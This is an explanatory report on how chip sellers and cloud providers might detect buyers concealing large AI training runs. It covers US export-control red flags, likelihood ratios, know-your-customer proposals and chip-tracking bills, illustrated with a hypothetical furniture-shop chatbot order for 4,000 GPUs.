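# Red flags for concealed AI training in hardware and cloud computing orders

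## Orders for AI computing power and what the seller can see

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A company or state must usually buy those chips or rent time on them, so a seller receives an order. A buyer who wants to keep the training secret has to give the seller some other reason for the order, and that reason may not match the equipment ordered.

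In a hypothetical case, a company asks a cloud provider for 4,000 data-centre GPUs for four months, all in one building and on the provider's fastest network, so that they can work on a single task. On the application form, the company says it runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions for a chain of furniture shops. A service like that handles many short, separate conversations, so it has no obvious use for 4,000 chips acting as one machine. The four-month term is also a poor fit, because shops usually need a chatbot for longer than that.

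The company may be secretly training a large model. Or it may be training one openly, and the employee who filled in the form described the firm's only current product. Or it may have a lot of investors' money and a poor idea of what it needs. How well can a seller or a government use the order to tell these cases apart, and how many honest customers would they trouble by trying?

### Chips, clusters and operations

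An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best known are GPUs (graphics processing units). A server usually holds several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of servers linked to work on one task. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators, within a server or rack or across the cluster.

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as replies to users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most computation-intensive part of developing a model. It also notes that large-scale deployment, like large-scale training, often takes thousands of chips in a high-performance cluster. So a large number of chips does not by itself distinguish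 training from inference.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The seller can work out a ceiling on that total from the order:

total FLOP = number of accelerators × FLOP per second for each × seconds of use

Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If each accelerator in the furniture-shop order ran at that speed for four months (about 10.4 million seconds), the total would be roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training never reaches top speed, but at 40% of it the total would still be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

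Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call this kind of total a "compute budget" in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The customer can use it for one big training run, several small ones, or running a finished model for the public, so the total is only an upper limit on any single task. In the furniture-shop case, the provider can therefore establish that the order is big enough to train a model above the EU's line, but not that the customer means to train one.

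### Buying and renting

A buyer of hardware may be several steps away from the company that designed the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the supply chain. Some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors rarely sell to end customers and instead supply a great many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world. A firm near the top of this chain may never speak to the people who will operate the machines.

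A compute provider, also called an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, rents out accelerators instead of selling them. It keeps them in a data centre and lets customers run their own software on them. The provider has to know what it has rented out and for how long so that it can bill the customer.

| | Hardware seller | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Yes |
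| Networking | Only the equipment in its own order | Yes |
| Place | Delivery address, and the installation address if the buyer gives it | Yes, the data centre it rents from |
| Period of use | No | Rental dates and hours used |
| Who pays | Yes | Yes |
| Stated use | If it asks | If it asks |
| Code, data and model | No | Normally no |

Sellers can ask customers for more information than the order form requires. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers request the customer's line of business, the end user's name and the location of the parent company's headquarters. These requests are part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service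 for.

Some entries in the table are more trustworthy than others. Heim and colleagues looked at what large and small compute providers collect, and judged that customers can potentially fake much of the identifying information, including names, billing addresses and the internet addresses they connect from. They judged that billing records of hardware and hours are "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter. In the furniture-shop case, the 4,000 GPUs and the four months are therefore more reliable than the buyer's claim about furniture shops. A specification mismatch is an order with features or quantities that the declared purpose does not need, or without features that it does need. Looking for one is useful because it tests the declared purpose against hardware records that the buyer cannot easily falsify.

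The customer's code, data and model, listed in the bottom row of the table, would establish whether the customer is concealing AI training, but Heim and colleagues report that providers typically cannot retain or inspect them, by design. Businesses would otherwise be unlikely to put their trade secrets on rented machines. A provider can also measure things like power use and network traffic, but only once the machines are running, after it has decided whether to accept the order.

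### Who, where and what

A buyer may conceal who the end user is, where the equipment will run, or what it will do. Evidence about one of these is often not evidence about another.

BIS gives the example of a customer who requests 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts. This suggests that the goods will end up in another country, but not that they will be used to train a model there. A newly founded company that will not name its owners may be a front for another buyer, but that buyer may want the chips for inference. With the furniture-shop order, only the use is in doubt, so even a perfect identity check would not help. The company could be exactly who it claims to be, and the provider knows where the machines are because they are in its own building.

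Delivery to any user, place or use other than the one declared is usually called diversion. Because the term covers all of these cases, it is easy to confuse them. A smuggled shipment counts as diversion even if the final owner only uses the chips to run a chatbot.

Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, end user and end use separately and rate the methods for checking each. They rate three methods for checking location "High" for effectiveness: on-site inspections, short-notice demands that an owner send back randomly chosen chips, and measurements of how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. For the end user, they rate stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks "Medium". For end use, they rate audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply "Medium" and cross-checks of the declared use against the customer's line of business "Low".

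That last method is closest to the furniture-shop problem. The ratings are two authors' judgements, not measured detection rates, but their order is what one would expect. Location can be measured, and ownership usually leaves some trace in company registers. How a general-purpose chip will be used next month depends partly on intention, and a prompt response confirming that the chip is in the right city doesn't reveal what it is computing.

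### Why anyone would hide a training run

Training a model is usually legal, and companies often publicise it, so a buyer needs a particular reason to hide it. At present the most pressing reason is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for some years could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became top importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the export rules because they ship nothing to the user.

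BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, changed that. Its stated aim is to hinder such companies from using US chips to train advanced models. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give these companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train or supply models on behalf of a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the end user may not be the customer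 named on the contract.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show people, so the declared purpose has legal weight. Suppose that a company based in China rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. Whether the chips' supplier needs a licence may depend on whether the company will use them to recommend products or to train a language model, even though the user, location and hardware are the same. A declaration may also be honest when the buyer signs the order and go out of date later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also applies when a data centre turns to a restricted use after the chips have arrived.

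Reporting rules give developers another motive for concealment. Some governments attach duties to training runs above a certain number of FLOP, as the EU does at 10^25. The United States had a reporting threshold under Executive Order 14110 of 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer who wants to appear to stay below a threshold only has to understate the size of its training run, which doesn't require a false name or a smuggling route. Heim and colleagues consider a customer who claims to have trained several smaller models rather than one large one; the provider would then check whether the usage fits that claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can verify or enforce thresholds without some view of how customers use computing power.

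The remaining motive is hypothetical. States might one day agree to limit the training of powerful models, and some might cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses are what a state claims and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for policing such agreements. The proposals for finding hidden capacity include satellite surveillance, power monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these methods only work once there is a facility to find, and the chips are ordered before then.

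### Red flags and how much they are worth

A red flag is a sign that calls for further inquiry before a sale proceeds, not proof of wrongdoing. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its standing guidance for exporters, describes red flags as abnormal circumstances which indicate that an export may be going to an inappropriate use, user or destination. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A seller may generally rely on what the customer says unless something looks abnormal, in which case the seller has a duty to ask about it. If the answer explains the abnormality, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should hold off or put the matter to BIS.

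An honest order that the seller flags is a false positive. Some false positives are unavoidable, and whether a sign is worth acting on depends a good deal on how often it turns up in honest orders. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the number of times more often a sign appears in orders that conceal training than in honest ones:

likelihood ratio = share of concealing orders with the sign ÷ share of honest orders with the sign

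In an order for several thousand accelerators, a request for the fastest available interconnect can be weak evidence of concealed training, even if most concealing orders include it. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that 90 of every 100 concealing orders include the request, and that 75 of every 100 honest orders of the same size do too, since many customers train models openly and others just want the best equipment. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, so the request should raise the seller's odds that the order conceals training by only a fifth. A seller who flagged every such order would be questioning three quarters of the honest customers who place orders of this size.

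A narrower sign is a request for the fastest interconnect from a buyer whose declared purpose has no use for it. This will be rarer in both groups. If it appears in 20 of every 100 concealing orders and 1 of every 100 honest ones, the likelihood ratio is now 20, although the hardware is the same as before. A seller who stopped every order with this sign would still miss 80 of every 100 concealing orders and stop 1 of every 100 honest ones.

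## Official red-flag lists for chip and server orders

BIS's general list of red flags is in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The list dates from 1996, long before anyone sold AI accelerators, and BIS had expanded it to 29 flags by January 2026.

The first twelve flags apply to any product. Most concern the buyer's behavior, such as offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, turning down routine installation and maintenance, or naming a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping) as the final destination. Only a couple concern whether the buyer could use the goods. One is the flag about the bakery that orders lasers, and another covers goods too advanced for the destination country, such as chip-making equipment bound for a place with no electronics industry.

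A later flag, for parts of military and satellite equipment, describes a customer who orders enough parts to service a hundred machines when the seller knows that the country has two. This is a very strong red flag because hardly any honest customer would place such an order, but it depends on the seller knowing how many machines the country owns. A seller of GPUs has no such figure, since two competent engineers could give very different estimates of how many accelerators a chatbot for furniture shops needs.

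### Flags for the chip industry

BIS added five flags about advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2023. It added eight more in December 2024, by the count of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Two of the thirteen describe specification mismatches. In one, a customer states that it will not make advanced chips but orders machines used mainly or only to make them. In the other, a factory orders a machine that is too advanced for anything it makes. BIS tells the seller to resolve this second mismatch before going further.

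BIS wrote no equivalent for AI accelerators, probably because the same data-centre GPU can train a model, run one or simulate the weather. Chip-making machines are more specialised, so a factory's choice of machine is good evidence of what it plans to make.

Most of the flags that apply to computing hardware concern the identity of the buyer or user. One applies when the ultimate owner or user of advanced computing equipment is uncertain. Another applies when a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally need a licence to receive US goods. A third applies when a new customer asks for an item the supplier designed or modified for a former customer now on that list. In this last case, the supplier can identify the buyer from the specification, but not the item's intended use.

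In January 2025, BIS introduced a red flag about training itself. BIS warned cloud providers that if they helped companies based outside a short list of allied countries train certain models, the trained parameters might later go to a country where sending them required a licence. The flag relied on a control on those parameters in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control in November 2026.

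### The eleven flags of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS published the *Industry Guidance* for sellers of AI chips, which lists eleven new red flags. They can be grouped by what each would reveal, though BIS does not group them itself.

| Sign | Mainly reveals | Compares the order with its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | End user | No |
| Customer received some before then and far more since | End user | No |
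| Customer has little or no online presence, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | End user | No |
| Customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list | End user | No |
| End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | End user | No |
| Cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China | End user | No |
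| Installation address is unknown, or the customer will not disclose its headquarters | Location and end user | No |
| Purchaser's address is in a country that needs a licence | Location | No |
| Customer gives only a home address and orders more chips than personal use would explain | Location | Yes: quantity |
| Data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips | Location | Yes: capacity of the site |
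| Recipient is, for example, a mail centre or a shop that does not sell electronics | End user and purpose | Yes: line of business |

The two flags about purchase history cover many honest companies. One applies to customers that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to customers that did and have since bought many more. BIS chose that date because its restrictions on these chips began that month, and a company that started buying afterwards may exist to get around them. But ChatGPT came out the following month, and legitimate demand for AI chips also rose steeply. The likelihood ratio for either flag alone is therefore probably not far above 1.

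Only three of the eleven flags compare the order with its use, and even these are better at finding diversion than hidden training. Someone who has 64 data-centre GPUs sent to a flat will presumably move them, and a mail centre will forward them. The flag about power and cooling is the most technical, but a seller can check it with simple arithmetic. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 500 of them need about 5 megawatts. If the data centre has only 2 megawatts, most of the servers can't run there, and the seller should ask where they will go. The operator may have a good answer, such as a new power line due in the spring. But a data centre with enough power passes this check whatever its operator intends to compute.

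Suppose the furniture-shop company in the earlier example had asked to buy its 4,000 GPUs instead of renting them. It has a website and a building with enough electricity, and it is willing to name its owners. It would probably trip the flag for companies that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, as would thousands of other firms. It might trip no other flag on the list, because the line-of-business flag is written for recipients such as freight forwarders and shops, and this company would receive the GPUs at its own data centre.

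### Certificates, attestations and the 10-megawatt line

The same guidance lists seven due-diligence actions, which BIS directs mainly at sales to new customers and to cloud providers. One of them does apply to the furniture-shop order. BIS asks sellers to evaluate the end user and end use, for example by checking whether the customer's line of business is consistent with the items it ordered. BIS doesn't explain how to judge this, and Avellar and Grunewald rated the same check "Low" for effectiveness.

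Two more actions are to check when the customer was incorporated (the example given is companies founded after October 2022) and whether any owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Sellers should also warn customers that US export rules apply to the goods. The remaining three actions are to obtain a certificate, obtain an attestation and carry out a size check.

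The end-user certificate is a signed statement in which the customer identifies all the proposed parties to the sale, gives the intended end use and certifies that it will not pass the chips on for restricted military-intelligence uses or for weapons of mass destruction. BIS separately suggests questions for the seller's own forms, including what the customer intends to do with the goods. The options are to use them, keep them in stock, resell them, provide cloud services with them (BIS mentions AI training here) or do something else. These options are very broad. A company that buys 4,000 GPUs for its own use can tick "used by the customer" whether it will run a chatbot or train a large language model, so the seller has no detailed purpose to compare with the order.

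In the data-centre attestation, the site's operator states in writing that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for that type of server. This helps suppliers detect a buyer who names a data centre with which it has no arrangement. An operator can sign a false statement, and BIS recommends that suppliers also visit the site or use independent certified auditors.

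The size check applies to data centres that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. BIS says that sites at or above this threshold merit additional scrutiny because they may be able to give companies in countries of concern access to many chips for training. Before allowing for cooling, ten megawatts is enough for about 1,000 eight-GPU servers, or 8,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in four months, which is twice the furniture-shop total and enough to train a very large model. The threshold is the only number in the guidance that relates to the scale of training, but a site that uses all its power to answer customers' questions can also meet it.

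*Rescind And Replace* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the approach as an attempt to get companies to do stricter voluntary checks under threat of enforcement. The threat depends on the legal meaning of "knowledge".

### What counts as knowledge

Many US export controls apply only if the seller knows something about the buyer or the use, but a seller can meet the legal definition of knowledge without having proof. The law firm MassPoint quotes the definition as including "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, which the authorities can infer if someone consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) argues that all the guidance BIS issued in May 2025 depends on this part of the definition.

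A seller also cannot protect itself by not asking about the end use. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If a salesperson hears that servers ordered for a chatbot are really for a weapons laboratory, the company may be liable even if nobody told its lawyers, so BIS advises firms to make sure that such information reaches senior officials.

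The same definition makes it risky for a seller to neglect the duty to ask about a red flag. In the case of the 2-megawatt data centre, the operator might resolve the flag by showing a contract for the new power line. If the operator stops replying and the seller ships anyway, the unexplained flag may later count as evidence that the seller knew of a violation. A seller who still has doubts can raise them with BIS by applying for a licence and wait for the decision.

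The duty to inquire concerns violations of export rules. A US start-up that hides a training run from its competitors may look odd to a seller, but hiding the run does not break these rules if the chips stay in the United States and no restricted party is involved.

### When training for a party based in China needs a licence

BIS (2025) issued a companion policy statement on AI training on the same day as the eleven flags. Under this statement, the fact that a model is for a party headquartered in China does not trigger a licence requirement on its own. There must also be knowledge that the model will serve a weapon of mass destruction, a military-intelligence purpose or a military-intelligence user. With that knowledge, the following may require a licence:

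- exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train models for or on behalf of a party headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country;
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a provider already has, while knowing that the new user will train models for such a party;
- providing support or services as a "US person", while knowing that this will or may assist such training.

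Suppose a seller knows that a cloud provider in Malaysia will use the chips it buys to train a shopping assistant for a retailer in Shanghai. The policy statement does not require a licence in this case. It does require one if the seller also knows there is a high probability that a military-intelligence agency will use the model, but a seller could hardly ever establish that from an order for servers.

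In its due diligence advice, BIS asks sellers to consider training that "may support" military-intelligence or weapons uses, whereas the licence requirement applies only when there is knowledge that the model will have such a use. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they broke no rule, which gave cloud providers a reason to be cautious even when they didn't need a licence.

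The policy statement applies to training and does not mention inference. It sets no minimum number of chips or FLOP, and neither BIS document lists a hardware feature that would distinguish a training order from an inference order.

### The rules in late 2026

Other licence requirements applied alongside the policy statement, and BIS changed them several times in 2026. The first change, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), loosened the controls. Since 15 January, BIS has reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026).

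The conditions announced by BIS (2026) require the Chinese purchaser to have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and an independent third party to test the product in the United States. Exporters must also identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries of concern, because a purchaser might rent the chips out (Mayer Brown, 2026). These customer checks would help to find a military laboratory behind a commercial buyer, but a Chinese company with a licence would have less reason than before to hide an ordinary commercial training run.

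Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country do not get the easier treatment and still face a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). The conditions now govern little trade. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the recipient itself is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Crowell & Moring (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023 and says the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left its status ambiguous. For a seller, the requirement makes the flags about hidden headquarters and parent companies much more important than any question about how the chips will be used. If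 a Malaysian buyer's parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence even if the chips will only be used for video recommendations.

The interim rule of November 2026 changed the seller's duties more deeply. It requires a licence when a data centre supplies restricted companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Under Supplement No. 3, a seller who sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word. Under the new rule, a seller supplying a foreign data centre must obtain information about how the centre checks its customers, including whether any of them have owners or controllers in restricted countries. National Law Review treats it as a red flag that the exporter must resolve if the data centre doesn't provide enough information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten go further, saying that if the information is missing, the law presumes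 the exporter knows of the restricted use.

The new rule also sets a lower threshold than the 2025 guidance. By the same arithmetic as before, 750 H100s in eight-GPU servers draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the power at which BIS had recommended extra scrutiny. However, the 10-megawatt threshold covers everything a site can run, while the new one covers only what restricted companies can use, added up across linked data centres.

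BIS claims that part of this control dates from 2023. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and Holland & Knight report BIS's position that this always included chips in a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user was such an entity. "Primary" means using more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive prohibition and points out that the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting. If BIS's reading holds, sellers may have to re-examine sales that their compliance staff approved in good faith.

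The rule exempts recommender systems only if the software is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommending things to users, and anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

Under the rule's new country controls, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Exporters using that exception must send BIS monthly reports. National Law Review's list of what the reports cover includes the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date, but not the declared purpose. BIS could use the reports to notice when a company has received far more chips than its known data centres can hold.

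### Bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would add checks after delivery. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, to reliably verify whether the chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site. The committee's version would also make chip makers report credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

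Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. She is right that "periodic" does not guarantee surprise, although the Commerce Department could still insist on surprise audits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected on other grounds, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him that tracking was feasible. He had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is more believable because, according to Eastland,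 Nvidia later announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track the location of its processors for US government audits.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland writes that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act. That act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass the whole package.

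The Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer at the buyer's company may well know what the chips are computing, which a location check can't show, and could report a false declaration if it breaks an export rule.

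### Japan and Malaysia

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has a checklist for exporters whose goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Much of it overlaps with the US list, including questions about the customer's business, the place of installation and abnormal demands for spare parts. Another question is whether the customer has requested the related equipment that the goods normally need. The US red flag about power and cooling is similar, but the Japanese question is more general and covers anything missing from the order. A seller of accelerators might therefore ask why a customer who wants to build a cluster has ordered no networking equipment, though the customer may have bought it from someone else.

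Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres themselves would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two figures can reveal missing or unused chips. If a data centre has imported 8,000 H100s but never draws more than 2 megawatts, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

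## Checking cloud orders against a stated purpose

A small cloud customer can open an account, enter a card number and start renting a machine within minutes. Large orders take longer because cloud companies usually cap the number of accelerators a new account can run, and a customer who wants more has to file a quota request, often with a few lines about the intended use. According to Heim and colleagues, customers either pay for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, or reserve machines for days or months.

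An order as large as the furniture-shop company's would probably go through a salesperson. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that customers have to request thousands of scarce GPUs in advance, and that purchases in the tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiation with a sales team. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, 4,000 GPUs for four months would cost about $29 million. The provider may look into the customer at this stage simply to make sure it can pay, and the contract will often state the total amount of computing.

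Providers also keep a lot of information about their customers for other reasons. Heim and colleagues compiled a list from conversations and the privacy policies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack. It includes legal names, government identity documents, bank and tax details, login locations and device language settings. Nearly all of this concerns who the customer is, and the list does not include the customer's reason for renting the machines.

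### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote their paper, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, measured in total FLOP. Providers can work out this total from their billing records. The threshold would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, and the government would review it regularly.

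A customer's total computing use grows over time, so the provider may not know at the start that the customer will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and the few companies that build leading models exceed it from the outset.

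The furniture-shop order is a borderline case. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The order exceeds that if the provider assumes the GPUs run at top speed, but falls slightly below it, at 1.7 × 10^25, if the provider assumes 40% of top speed. Egan and Heim add that developers make repeated attempts, and that their total computing can be two to four times what the final training run takes. If so, a company that used 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP might end up with a model trained on only 4 to 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

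Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer company and its directors against government registries. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would explain in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, give details of anyone it sublets the machines to.

The provider would then watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. Egan and Heim give the examples of a customer that buys more computing than its project should need, and one that said it would deploy a finished model but whose pattern of use suggests training. They also propose that providers consider reporting a customer to the government if it asks for far more computing than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

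Egan and Heim admit that a stated purpose is hard to verify, especially because some cloud companies offer "confidential" machines whose contents the companies have no technical means of inspecting. They suggest starting with the type of cluster, the networking between the GPUs and the number of chip-hours, which all tend to vary with the purpose. Customers generally have to specify these when they order, so the provider can compare the order with the stated purpose without access to code or data.

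This means the check takes little effort, and it would probably work in the furniture-shop case because the company itself supplied both the purpose and the specification that contradicts it. But Egan and Heim give no figures for how much training orders differ from inference orders, and they present the idea as a starting point for research. The comparison also can't detect a false purpose that is consistent with the order.

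### Classifying an order by its hardware

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, worked out the idea in more detail. They call it workload classification, where a workload is any computing task a customer runs. The simplest method they describe uses only the number and type of devices the customer requests. As of 2024, they thought a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network was much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. They say such a request could justify a closer look if the rental period is also long enough.

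The furniture-shop order is several times smaller than that, so its size alone would be a weaker sign. It stands out because of what the company said it was for. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations of this kind systematically, in the following way:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model efficiently. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise.
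2. It verifies the identity of anyone who asks for one of these configurations, and asks what they will use it for.
3. Once the machines are running, software compares the activity with the declaration.
4. Staff follow up the cases in which the software is unsure.

The first two steps happen before the provider hands over any machines. The third depends on software that has worked well in research settings, though Heim and colleagues doubt that the results would fully carry over to commercial data centres.

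Six interviews with large and small commercial compute providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024, indicated that providers often already collect data on how their clusters and individual machines are working. They use this data to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. Because providers often have this data already, the interviews suggest that monitoring would need little new equipment. However, six interviews is a small sample, and providers that study workloads to run their data centres better have had no reason to check whether customers lied about them.

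Heim and colleagues also assessed how easily a customer could falsify each type of record:

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card, internet address, device | Yes | Potentially, much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes | Highly difficult or impossible |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
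| Activity of each accelerator and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not rated |

The order is the only technical record the provider has before the machines start. The table does not list the declared purpose, which would belong with the names and addresses.

If an order doesn't match its stated purpose, the provider can ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual transfer. The provider may also want evidence. Heim and colleagues see some promise in "confidential computing", in which a sealed-off part of the chip can certify a fact about a task without revealing the rest. A customer might use this to prove how much computing a training run took, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

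### What has changed since the two papers

Egan and Heim thought that a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would cover only a handful of models. They also expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which is an increase of between 8 and 64 times over three years. A threshold set in 2023 and left unchanged would probably apply to many developers far from the frontier by late 2026. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for this reason.

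Both papers also separate training from inference more sharply than developers now do. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep its chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers or takes actions and then learns from the results. This kind of training run includes a lot of inference, so a provider looking for the 2024 pattern might miss it.

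The market has also become less concentrated. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of US providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, and believed that US technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres. Much of the current concern is about smaller companies outside the US. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes one of them, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

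### The proposed US rule of January 2024

The US government began planning identity checks for cloud customers before either paper appeared. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record who was opening accounts, to counter malicious hacking. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to also require a report whenever a foreign customer used a US provider to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

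The same order required companies to report any cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Because the definition included networking, unconnected chips would not have counted.

In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to implement the duties on cloud providers. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes covering all foreign customers and their beneficial owners, however little computing they rented. Providers would also have had to report large training runs by foreign customers. Critics objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, mainly because of the checks on small customers.

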